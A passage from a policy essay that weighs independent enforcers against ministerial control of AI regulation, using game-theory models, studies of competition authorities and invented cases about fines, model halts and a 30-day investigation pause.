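The company will do the tests if the chance of a penalty, multiplied by 10, is more than 4, which requires a chance above 40%. That chance depends on detection as well as punishment, so an enforcer that detects half of all breaches must punish more than 80% of the breaches it detects. If it detects fewer than 40%, even complete independence won't persuade the company, and the government should spend its money on investigators or raise the penalty. South Korea's maximum AI fine is so small that an independent enforcer could do little with it.

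Punishing innocent companies also weakens the incentive to comply. If a company that does the tests may still be fined, the tests are worth doing in this example only if they reduce that risk by more than 40 percentage points. An enforcer who punishes 90% of offenders and mistakenly punishes 20% of innocent companies still gives the company a reason to comply, because the tests reduce its risk by 70 points. A minister who wants to hurt a critic might punish that company 90% of the time whether or not it did the tests, which would remove its incentive to spend 4 on them as thoroughly as political leniency could.

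Another argument for independence is that independent officials make fewer mistakes. *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* (Koop and Hanretty, 2018) discusses this argument. An independent agency may find it easier to hire specialists and consultants, and it has less need to clear its work with generalists in a ministry. However, expertise takes effort to acquire, and perhaps only officials who care strongly about the policy and expect to stay will make that effort. Agencies can also recruit experts without being independent, as Britain's AI Security Institute did while it was part of a ministry.

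### Whether reputation could do the same job

A minister who expects to handle more cases has a reason to be strict in this one. If the next company sees the minister forgive a breach, it will skip its own tests, harming the public by 5. Forgiving gains the minister 2 now, so the minister will punish the breach if he or she gives that later harm at least 40% of the weight of a present one. A minister who expects to be in another job by then may give it less weight than that.

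Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, worked this out for inflation. In their model, a government's cost in each period is

(a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, a measures how much inflation hurts, and b measures the benefit of surprising people with more of it. A government that could bind itself would choose zero inflation, at zero cost. One that decides afresh each time chooses inflation of b/a. People expect that, so the government gets no benefit from surprise and bears a cost of b²/2a.

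If people believe a promise of zero inflation, the government can gain b²/2a by breaking it. People then stop trusting the government for one period, and it loses the same amount. But the government gives that loss less weight because it comes later, so the threat of losing trust isn't enough to keep inflation at zero. The threat can still support a promise of low inflation. The less the government cares about the future, the closer inflation comes to the level it would reach with no promise at all.

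Reputation is probably even weaker in AI enforcement, because there are few leading developers and few serious cases on which a minister could build a record. Reputation also depends on companies being able to see what happened. A minister who can get a case dropped in secret keeps the data centre and loses no reputation over that case, although companies that know how easily cases disappear may stop believing any promise. Publishing the reasons for closing a case would help with both problems.

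### When a rigid enforcer does harm

An enforcer can care too much about the rule, as Rogoff (1985) showed for central bankers in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*. A country can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, because people will then expect less inflation. But when a large shock hits the economy, that banker will let employment swing too much in order to keep prices steady. Rogoff concluded that the best central banker gives inflation a large but finite weight.

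The same trade-off appears if the invented rule covers 100 companies. With the forgiving minister, all of them skip the tests, and the public loses 500. With a rigid enforcer, suppose 95 comply and five break the rule by accident. The public loses 5 from each breach and 2 from each punishment, for a total of 35. Now suppose one of the five supplies software that hospitals can't quickly replace, and the enforcer orders it off the market. The loss from that punishment is 40 instead of 2, which raises the total to 73. If a more flexible enforcer spared that company, the total would be 33.

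Even the rigid enforcer does far better than the minister, but the flexible enforcer does best. That is a reason to let ministers tell an enforcer about the hospitals, as the Shawcross doctrine would.

But companies will anticipate the flexibility too. A developer that knows hospitals depend on its software can expect to be spared, so it has no reason to do the tests. The exception would then protect the companies whose failures could do the most damage. It is probably best to limit the exception to the enforcement measure that would cause the harm. The enforcer could let the hospitals keep using the software but still find a breach and impose the fine of 10.

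Svensson's later paper *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* offers a better solution than appointing a central banker with unusual preferences. The government sets the bank's inflation target and leaves it free to decide how to meet it. With the right target, this removes the bias towards inflation without making employment more volatile, at least if a rise in unemployment doesn't persist. This resembles having ministers publish the objectives of an AI law and the enforcer decide the cases. The comparison is loose because anyone can check an inflation rate, but people disagree about whether a model is safe enough.

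Central banks are also an imperfect guide because an interest rate affects almost everyone a little, while a competition authority's decision can cost one company a large sum. The OECD's *Independence of Competition Authorities* (2016) cites the economist John Vickers's view that this makes capture a greater risk for competition authorities than for central banks. An AI regulator supervising a few dozen large developers would face the same risk.

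### A tariff threat as a game

Independence might also protect enforcement from pressure by foreign governments. Bruegel, which recommends an independent enforcer for the EU's online platform law but not yet for AI, supports this with a simple game-theory model of the EU and the United States. The EU decides whether to enforce its rules against an American company, and the United States decides whether to impose a tariff.

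Bruegel uses letters for the payoffs, but numbers are easier to follow. Suppose enforcement raises the EU's payoff by 3 and lowers the United States' by 2, and a trade war lowers the EU's payoff by 5 and the United States' by 4.

| | United States imposes a tariff | United States does not |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforces | EU −2, US −6 | EU 3, US −2 |
| EU does not enforce | EU −5, US −4 | EU 0, US 0 |

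If both sides decide freely, the EU enforces, because its payoff is 3 higher when it does, whatever the United States does. The United States' payoff is always 4 higher without a tariff, so it does not impose one. The EU therefore ends up with a payoff of 3 and the United States with −2.

The United States can improve its result by committing to impose a tariff whenever the EU enforces. The EU then gets −2 if it enforces and 0 if it doesn't, so it gives way. The threat works because a trade war would hurt the EU more than enforcement would benefit it. If the EU believes the threat, the United States loses nothing by making it.

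Bruegel then supposes that an independent agency will enforce the rules whatever happens, which removes the bottom row of the table. The United States can choose only between −6 with a tariff and −2 without one, so it has nothing to gain from a tariff. Bruegel concludes that retaliation would become "increasingly untenable".

That conclusion depends on the United States still being able to back down. When the threat worked, it was because the United States had committed itself and could not back down. If that commitment still holds when the EU makes its own, the result is a trade war, with payoffs of −2 for the EU and −6 for the United States, and the EU would have done better to keep the option of giving way.

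So the EU has to judge how likely the United States is to carry out the threat. If that probability is q, an independent enforcer gives the EU an average of 3 − 5q, compared with 0 for giving way. Independence is better for the EU if q is below 60%. If the EU would lose 15 from the tariff instead of 5, q would have to be below 20%.

Bruegel's own evidence on this is discouraging. Bruegel suggests that the second Trump administration seems to commit itself to retaliation that hurts its own side, citing the 2025 tariffs on vehicles from Canada and Mexico, which damaged American manufacturers. The United States might also accept a loss of 6 in one dispute to make its threats more believable in others. On the other hand, the US Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the president needs Congress's authorisation for such tariffs. Another law still lets him retaliate against foreign acts that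 discriminate against American business, but court limits on his power to impose tariffs make it harder for him to commit to them.

The other government must also believe that the enforcer is independent. Bruegel calls the American threats over Ofcom's investigation of X empty, since British ministers don't control Ofcom's investigations or fines. But Ofcom's independence is harder to believe in when a technology secretary publicly tells it to hurry. In the BAE case, the ambassador doubted the Saudis would accept that ministers couldn't stop a prosecutor.

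Politicians can still give way to a threat after delegating enforcement, because they can change the law. The EU could weaken the AI Act in response to a threat even if the threat couldn't stop a case. That would still be better than quietly delaying a case, because the change would apply to every company and the European Parliament would have to vote on it.

Finally, the game assumes that enforcement is always good for the EU. If the enforcer has made a mistake, the same commitment would lead the EU into a trade war over a bad decision. Independence is therefore more useful against threats if companies can quickly appeal to a court.

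### Independence and the quality of enforcement

Much of the best evidence on independence comes from competition authorities. They investigate companies for breaches and often impose fines, much as an AI regulator would.

Koop and Hanretty studied authorities in 30 OECD countries from 2005 to 2014, with 315 yearly observations. They scored each authority's formal independence on 18 features of its legal design, such as how long its head serves, whether politicians can overturn its decisions and where its money comes from. They measured quality by star ratings from *Global Competition Review*, a trade publication. Its editors base the ratings on their own judgement and a survey of people who deal with the authorities, mostly lawyers and economists.

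More independent authorities received better ratings, even after Koop and Hanretty controlled for staff numbers, legal powers, EU membership and how effective the country's government was overall. An otherwise average authority's chance of receiving at least four stars out of five rose from 20% to just over 40% if its independence was in the top fifth. Adding 100 staff had a smaller effect.

Formal duties to report to politicians didn't improve the ratings. For enforcers in the top fifth for these duties, the chance of a four-star rating fell to 11.6%, although the effect was not significant in every version of the analysis. The duties were mostly routine, such as annual plans and budgets, so the result isn't evidence against requiring an enforcer to explain particular decisions.

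This is the strongest single finding in favour of independence, but it has two weaknesses. Koop and Hanretty compared more and less independent agencies but left out authorities that were part of a ministry, such as the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, so they couldn't estimate what a country like South Korea would gain by moving enforcement out of a ministry. The ratings are also partly circular, because *Global Competition Review* gives credit for pursuing politically sensitive cases and for not settling too readily. An authority may therefore earn stars just for looking independent.

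There are also large exceptions. Germany's Federal Cartel Office received five stars despite having one of the lowest scores for formal independence. Mexico's authority had the highest score after a 2013 reform but received three stars.

Germany may be less of an exception if what matters is how much politicians interfere in practice. Ma (2010), in *Competition authority independence, antitrust effectiveness, and institutions*, found that an authority's effectiveness was associated with its de facto independence but not its formal independence. Koop and Hanretty cite their own earlier work, among other studies, as evidence that formal independence tends to bring more de facto independence, at least in established democracies. Gilardi and Maggetti point out that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for de facto independence. Both can be right, so a parliament that legislates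 for formal independence may make de facto independence more likely but can't guarantee it.

Results in the wider economy give more reason for scepticism. Guidi (2015), in *The Impact of Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*, compared competition authorities in the 27 countries then in the EU, using 432 observations from 1993 to 2009. These authorities enforce very similar law but differ widely in formal independence, so they make a good test. Countries with more independent authorities should have attracted more foreign investment if investors trusted those authorities more, and had lower prices if companies feared them more. Guidi found that independence had no significant effect on either.

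Guidi's result is weak evidence against independence, because both measures are far removed from an authority's work. Prices depend on billions of transactions, as he acknowledges, and in his full model of investment none of the other economic and political factors had a significant effect either. Bruegel is only partly right that Guidi confirmed Ma's finding that independence on paper has no effect. He found no effect of formal independence on these two measures, but he did not test de facto independence.

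A few years earlier, Guidi's *Does Independence Affect Regulatory Performance* had reached a more favourable conclusion, finding that authorities with more formal independence investigated more cases and issued more decisions. But the number of cases is a poor measure of credibility. In the invented example, the credible enforcer never fines anyone, because the company does the tests. A busy authority may be vigorous or may have failed to deter anyone. The number of cases also doesn't show whether the decisions were right.

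Research on other regulators is similarly mixed. According to Bruegel, Koop and Jordana (2022) reviewed studies of utilities and financial services and found that they tended to show either a significant positive effect of independence or none. Jordana and Rosas studied bank regulators in 81 countries and concluded that the benefits of independence depend largely on a country's politics. In its paper, the OECD called independence a prerequisite for effective competition enforcement but acknowledged that the evidence linking the two was "very limited".

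Bruegel reports that Gilardi (2002) found western European governments often created independent agencies to make regulation more credible and to shield it from elections. This supports the theory's account of politicians' motives. It doesn't show that the agencies achieved these goals, though people sometimes cite such research as if it did.

Gilardi's later work, as the OECD describes it, also suggests that credibility matters most for economic regulators, because investors need to know that the rules will last. AI safety is somewhat different because the main worry is whether developers expect punishment for a breach. None of these studies tested that directly, and none covered prosecutors or AI regulators.

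### Influence from companies and legislators

Bruegel also cites three studies as evidence that political interference distorts enforcement, but two of them are about lobbying by companies. Lambert (2019) found that American bank regulators were 44.7% less likely to begin enforcement action against banks that lobbied them. Fidrmuc and co-authors (2018) found that competition authorities were less likely to challenge or block a merger if the buyer had lobbied more beforehand.

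These findings don't show that independence from ministers would help. Banks can lobby an independent regulator directly, and American bank regulators include the Federal Reserve, one of the country's most insulated agencies. If a regulator hears less from ministers, companies may make up a larger share of those it listens to. Reducing companies' influence takes other measures, such as publishing records of meetings and restricting the jobs officials may take when they leave. Lambert's figure also calls for some caution, because banks that lobby may differ from other banks in ways that affect how regulators treat them.

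The third study, Mehta and co-authors (2020), found that mergers received relatively favourable reviews if they involved the home districts of powerful members of Congress who sat on committees overseeing the competition authorities. Legislators can influence an agency through hearings and budgets even though they cannot dismiss its head, so protecting an enforcer from the president or a minister would not prevent this kind of influence. An AI regulator could face the same pressure from a legislator whose district expects a data centre.

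### Does independence cause good enforcement?

Countries that respect the law may be more willing to create independent regulators and also more likely to enforce rules well. Independence would then look effective even if it did nothing. Koop and Hanretty control for government effectiveness, which reduces this problem but can't remove it. They also checked whether poor ratings led governments to impose more reporting duties, and found no convincing evidence that they did. They did not report the same check for independence.

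The bias can also make independence look less useful than it is in comparisons between countries. A government with a poor reputation has more to gain from an independent regulator, because investors don't trust its ministers, so governments like that may create the most independent agencies. This might help explain why Guidi found no effect on foreign investment.

Comparing the same country before and after a reform avoids only some of these problems. When Greece made its competition authority much more independent, the authority's ratings rose from between 2 and 2.5 stars to between 3 and 3.5. The Netherlands also increased formal independence when it created a new authority in 2013, but its rating fell from 4 to 3.5. Neither case is strong evidence about the effect of independence, because Greece was making many other changes during its debt crisis and the Dutch reform also merged several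 regulators.

The US Federal Trade Commission may soon provide a better test. It scored high for formal independence and reached five stars in Koop and Hanretty's data, but in June 2026 the Supreme Court removed its commissioners' protection from dismissal. Researchers could compare its later cases with those of similar authorities abroad. However, Trump had dismissed two commissioners more than a year before the ruling, so it will be hard to say when the commission's independence ended, or to separate the effect of the legal change from the effect of Trump himself.

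## Accountability: what each safeguard protects and what it costs

Even if independent enforcers make better decisions, someone still needs to be able to check how they use their power. An AI regulator could take a product away from hospitals that rely on it. Most safeguards that keep ministers out of such decisions also remove a way for voters to correct them.

### The case against insulation

The most basic objection to an independent enforcer is that nobody elected it. In *Competition agencies, independence, and the political process*, Kovacic (2011) describes a completely insulated agency, which politicians could not instruct or control through its budget, whose decisions courts could barely review, and whose records outsiders could not see. Kovacic, a former chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), thinks most countries would find such an agency illegitimate. He would let politicians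 comment freely on general policy but keep them out of particular cases.

Kovacic would also stop politicians from forcing through or blocking an agency's own binding rules. That goes too far for AI safety, where elected politicians should control the rules. A narrow mandate better answers the democratic objection. *Non-Majoritarian Regulators in Democratic Systems* points out that when governments insulated competition authorities from political control, they deliberately limited those authorities' mandates. Unelected officials who can only decide whether a company broke a rule passed by parliament have much less power than those who can change the rule.

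Voters may also want some officials to be insulated from political control. *Strengthening the institutions* (Pagel, McKee and Flynn, 2025) reports a British poll in which supporters of every party backed independent expert bodies. Respondents did not want a new government, even one they had voted for, to take more control of these bodies. The poll suggests that voters do not always see independence as a loss of democracy, though it was not about AI enforcement.

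Another objection is that independence from ministers does not prevent capture. A House of Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture in AI, according to SCL, a British society for technology law. Campaigners can also capture a regulator, and one that recruited mainly from AI safety groups might treat every risk as unacceptable. Enforcers may also favour their own country's firms without any minister asking. Mariniello, Neven and Padilla (2015), in *Antitrust, Regulatory Capture and Economic Integration*, argue that this bias would fade if governments agreed that competition law's only aim was to protect consumers. An AI law could similarly make preventing harm the enforcer's only aim. Giving the decision back to a minister is a poor way to prevent capture, because companies lobby ministers too.

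Independence also makes it easier for ministers to avoid blame. Bruegel sees an advantage in agencies acting as "lightning rods" for anger about unpopular decisions, but this is a disadvantage for voters. Publishing the enforcer's requested and actual budgets side by side would make it harder for a minister to blame an understaffed enforcer.

Bruegel's warning that a separate agency may lose its influence over new laws comes from a 2016 paper by Kovacic and Mariniello, who also wrote Bruegel's recommendations. Mariniello evidently takes this risk seriously. In September 2025 he wrote for Bruegel that the Commission could not be both a political body and a credible watchdog, yet six months later he advised leaving AI enforcement with the Commission for now. A duty to consult the enforcer on every draft law would reduce the risk.

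Kovacic adds that politicians who feel shut out may bypass an agency by giving its powers to someone else. Legislators also tend to give narrower powers to agencies they cannot influence. An AI enforcer fully insulated from politics might therefore have few powers.

Finally, each new body makes coordination harder. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many British regulators deal with some of the harms of AI but nobody coordinates their work. In an emergency, officials could waste hours working out who is in charge.

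### When a politician should decide

*The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) models which decisions to give to politicians and which to "judges". Judges here are any officials who cannot lose their jobs over a decision, including civil servants with secure tenure.

In the model, somebody chooses between two actions, and later makes a second choice of the same kind. The public thinks one action is better and is right with probability p. An official knows which is better, but shares the public's aims only with probability π. A politician faces an election between the two decisions, and a judge does not. Suppose p is 0.6, π is 0.7 and each correct decision is worth 1 to the public. If voters do not find out whether the first decision was right before the election, the results are:

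| Who decides | Expected value to the public | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| The public, by referendum | 2p | 1.20 |
| A judge | 2π | 1.40 |
| A politician who cares most about re-election | p + π | 1.30 |
| A politician who cares most about the decision | π[1 + π + 2p(1 − π)] | 1.44 |

A politician who cares most about re-election does what is popular, which Maskin and Tirole call pandering. A politician who cares most about the decision is no more likely than a judge to get the first decision right, but voters learn something from it and can replace a politician who seems not to share their aims. That advantage explains the difference between 1.44 and 1.40.

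Maskin and Tirole conclude that politicians should make momentous decisions, such as whether to go to war, because they are likely to care more about their place in history than about the next election. Judges are better suited to technical decisions, because finding the right answer takes effort, and a politician who might lose office by acting on it has less reason to make that effort. Judges are also better if there is a large enough risk that the majority will mistreat a minority.

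On this reasoning, an insulated enforcer should decide whether a company broke a reporting rule, because the question is technical and too minor to affect a minister's legacy. An unpopular foreign company is also exposed to majority pressure, much as a minority is. It is harder to say who should order a halt to a dangerous model, because that decision is both technical and momentous.

The model assumes that voters can see what the politician decided. They cannot judge a minister's private request that an enforcer drop a case, so the main benefit of letting a politician decide disappears. If voters are likely enough to learn before the election whether a decision was right, even a politician who cares most about re-election will choose correctly. After a halt, however, they may never find out, because nobody can see the disaster it prevented. A minister could therefore be tempted to order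 or refuse a halt according to what is popular at the time.

Pandering can be hard to tell from good service. Maskin and Tirole cite research showing that consumers pay less for electricity in American states that elect their regulators. These regulators may be protecting customers, or they may be winning votes at the expense of future investment. The same doubt applies to the elected Attorneys General who enforce AI laws in California and New York.

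### Eight safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Where it helped | Where it failed | What it costs in democratic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure appointment | Canada's prosecutor stood by her decision on SNC-Lavalin | The chair of Britain's competition authority stepped down under pressure | A new government inherits officials it did not choose |
| Limits on specific directions | Canada's duty to publish them probably discouraged one | President Trump openly singled out Anthropic | A ban stops ministers correcting a bad decision |
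| Open general directions | Korean legislators could debate the pause in AI investigations | Ministers in 1924 kept a secret veto over political prosecutions | Very little, because ministers still control policy |
| Protected funding | Two EU financial regulators charge fees to the firms they supervise | A US senator threatened the FTC's budget | Legislators lose a yearly check |
| Separate location | Unclear, because Japan changed much else when it moved its nuclear regulator | The White House pressed the separate US nuclear regulator | Ministers lose close contact with experts |
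| Published reasons | The Pentagon's memorandum showed a judge how weak its case was | Robert Wardle recorded little about why he dropped the BAE case | None, though some secrets may come out |
| Court review | A judge blocked one designation of Anthropic | An appeals court upheld the other | Unelected judges have the last word on a case |
| Parliamentary scrutiny | Canadian MPs heard the Attorney General's account of the pressure | Powerful members of Congress saw mergers in their districts treated gently | None, but legislators may seek favours |

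Publishing political directions restrains politicians who would be embarrassed by them, but not those who expect applause. In Canada, the duty to publish a direction made it politically risky to overrule the prosecutor, whereas Trump announced his order against Anthropic on social media himself. Publicity therefore works better against favours to companies than against attacks on unpopular ones, which call for a ban on specific directions and a court to enforce it.

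The evidence is also mixed on how much job security matters. Wardle resisted commercial arguments for a year despite an insecure contract, while the British competition chair left less than halfway through a five-year term. In Poland, the head of the competition agency lost his job in January 2016 after a change of government, according to King's College London's *The diminishing returns of ever greater profile of competition enforcement* (2016). He had served less than two years. A board is harder to replace all at once than a single head, especially if its members' terms end in different years. The drawback is that voters who elect a government to change the regulator may have to wait for that change.

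An agency's place in government only partly determines how exposed it is to political pressure. The Antitrust Division of the US Justice Department is part of a ministry, and the president can dismiss its head. Yet Kovacic wrote in 2011 that reports of direct political interference in its cases were rare. Unlike the Division, the FTC, which stood outside the ministries, gave the chairs of congressional committees confidential briefings on pending cases. Custom protected the Division, but a president can drop a custom at any time. Fels and Jennings (2016), in *Competition Agencies*, note that a stand-alone regulator may not fit some countries' systems of government, so those countries have to rely on other safeguards. CERRE suggested separate teams inside the Commission, and also described splitting the Commission into a political executive, a regulatory authority and a market agency. The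 split would separate enforcement from trade policy much more thoroughly, but it would remake the EU's central institution to solve a problem that a smaller agency might solve.

Every way of funding an enforcer has drawbacks. In 2002 Senator Ernest Hollings opposed a plan by the FTC and the Justice Department to divide competition cases between them. He chaired the subcommittee that set their budgets, and the Justice Department withdrew from the plan after he threatened to cut that funding, according to Kovacic. Funding the enforcer through fees would avoid this pressure, but merger fees shrink in a recession, and an agency that keeps its fines has a reason to find breaches and accept poor settlements. AI has so few leading developers that a fee-funded enforcer in a small country might lose much of its income if one of them stopped selling there. A budget that parliament sets for several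 years seems safer than fees, though legislators would have less chance to punish waste.

Stephenson's *Court of Public Opinion* (2004) gives one reason a government might let a court overrule it. In its model of lawmaking, voters will make a government accept a court's veto if they learn more from the court's opposition to a law than from the government's support for it. Something similar could apply to enforcement. People have more reason to believe a minister who calls a company dangerous if a judge who was free to disagree has not done so. But judges may defer so much on national security, as they did in the BAE case, that voters learn little from their agreement.

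Some people want politicians to have more influence over enforcement. Costa-Cabral and Nowag's *Political Accountability of the Commission for its Competition Policy* (2024) argues that legislators, courts and administrative rules do too little to constrain the Commission, and that it should answer more to the European Parliament. The Parliament's Socialists and Democrats, who commissioned the paper, would gain influence from this. The proposal could be compatible with plans for a more independent EU digital enforcer if the Parliament keeps to policy and closed cases. Kovacic suggests hearings on completed cases, published data, explanations of decisions not to prosecute, and later studies of what each decision achieved.

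On 13 October 2026, British MPs similarly questioned former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then the companies, then the AI Security Institute and government officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). MPs can use hearings like this to find out whether safety rules work, without pressing anyone to decide a case in a particular way.

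The British government's plans for reporting on its own powers are weaker. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Sixth sitting) Debate* (2026) records a complaint that the technology minister would have to report on the use of the bill's powers only every five years, while neighbouring countries review their approach every three. A minister who used a power badly may well have left office before the report is due. The bill would also let the minister use regulations to relax the rules on consultation and parliamentary scrutiny for a code of practice. An amendment in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) would have removed that power.

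### A late report and a dangerous model

Suppose a developer has to report serious incidents within 72 hours and takes three months. To decide on a fine, an enforcer must find out when the company knew about the incident and whether it had an excuse. A minister is unlikely to know more about this than the investigators do. The fine can also wait for a hearing and an appeal. National security might justify keeping some details secret, but it hardly affects whether the report was late. Ministers should set the deadline and the maximum fine, and leave individual cases to the enforcer.

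The case for involving ministers is much stronger when an enforcer is considering whether to halt a dangerous model. Ministers may know that a hostile government has stolen it, or that the army depends on it. Hours may also matter, because if the developer is about to publish the model for anyone to download, a halt that comes a day late may be useless, as nobody can recall the copies. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces part of a letter from the AI Security Institute that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read to MPs on 30 November 2026. In it, the institute said that companies were using AI to build their next models, with evidence that this was speeding up development.

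Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that members of the House of Lords called in September for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. Sobel's amendment would let ministers act in an "AI security or operational emergency", and "operational" could cover much more than a dangerous model.

A minister could use a halt against a critic, or prevent one to protect an investor. Ordering a halt and preventing one are separate powers, and a law could give a minister the first without the second.

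To illustrate with invented numbers how the choice might work, suppose that the enforcer and the minister each miss 20% of real dangers and wrongly want to halt 5% of safe models, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Who can order a halt | Real dangers missed | Safe models halted |
|---|---|---|
| The enforcer alone | 20% | 5% |
| Either of them | 4% | 9.75% |
| Only both together | 36% | 0.25% |

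Letting either of two authorities order a halt alone catches far more dangers than requiring both to agree, but it nearly doubles the number of mistaken halts. That trade-off is reasonable if a halt lasts three days, but not if it lasts a year and ruins the company. One sensible rule would let either authority order a short halt that ends automatically unless both agree to extend it and a judge approves.

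Requiring both a minister and an enforcer to sign protects less if they make the same mistakes. If both rely on one faulty test, both will be wrong. In the BAE case, Wardle and the ministers all relied heavily on one ambassador. The second signature also adds no protection if the minister pressures the enforcer to agree.

National security is a strong reason to involve ministers, but the term is dangerously flexible, so the law should define it. The cyber security bill would give British ministers some power of this kind. A government amendment in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) describes directions for circumstances "involving a risk to national security interests". MPs voted 258 to 151 against requiring the government to keep a register of states that threaten British cyber security for use with these powers, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber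 Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. A register might have revealed too much to those states, but MPs could have compared ministers' claims with it.

### A 30-day pause

Suppose an AI regulator is investigating a developer that failed to report a break-in by one of its agents. Researchers then discover a flaw in software that hospitals and power companies use. The developer's security engineers are helping to repair it, but the investigators need to interview those same engineers. The minister, who is also negotiating with the developer over a data centre, directs the regulator to pause the investigation for 30 days.

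The reason may be good, but outsiders cannot tell whether the data centre influenced the minister. The law should require the minister to consult the regulator first, then publish the direction with the reason, the end date and the regulator's opinion. It should also require the developer to preserve its records during the pause, and it should extend any legal deadline for penalising the developer by 30 days so that the pause cannot end the case.

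The developer could go to court but has no reason to, because it benefits. The regulator knows the most and may object strongly, but its head might hope for a second term, and a public body may not have the right to sue its own minister, though the statute could grant it. A competitor would have the money to sue and an obvious motive of its own. People harmed by the break-in, or a campaign group, would have a better reason, but whether a court would hear them depends on the country. English judges heard two campaign groups in the BAE case.

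Time is a bigger obstacle. A 30-day pause would end long before a ruling as slow as the one in Anthropic's case, so a challenger would need a court that could suspend the direction within days. A German court did something like this in 2016. A minister had openly allowed a merger, and the court blocked it while considering an appeal, according to King's College London. The challengers then dropped their case after talks among six parties. A private challenger can always settle, which is another reason to give the regulator its own right to sue.

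The court would ask whether the repair work was the kind of emergency the law describes, and whether the minister had considered a milder step, such as postponing only the interviews. A second pause should require new facts and a judge's approval in advance. Otherwise a minister could renew the pause every month until people lost interest.

Countries disagree about whether to allow such a direction. Canada and Australia let the Attorney General direct prosecutors in a particular case if the direction is public, but New Zealand's law on public bodies gives ministers no such power. A New Zealand minister could still write to the regulator about the engineers, and a reasonable regulator would probably postpone the interviews. The Canadian approach matters mainly when the regulator has read the letter and still wants to go ahead with them. That is when the minister's reasons most need checking,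 but also when an elected politician has the strongest case for being able to overrule a stubborn official.
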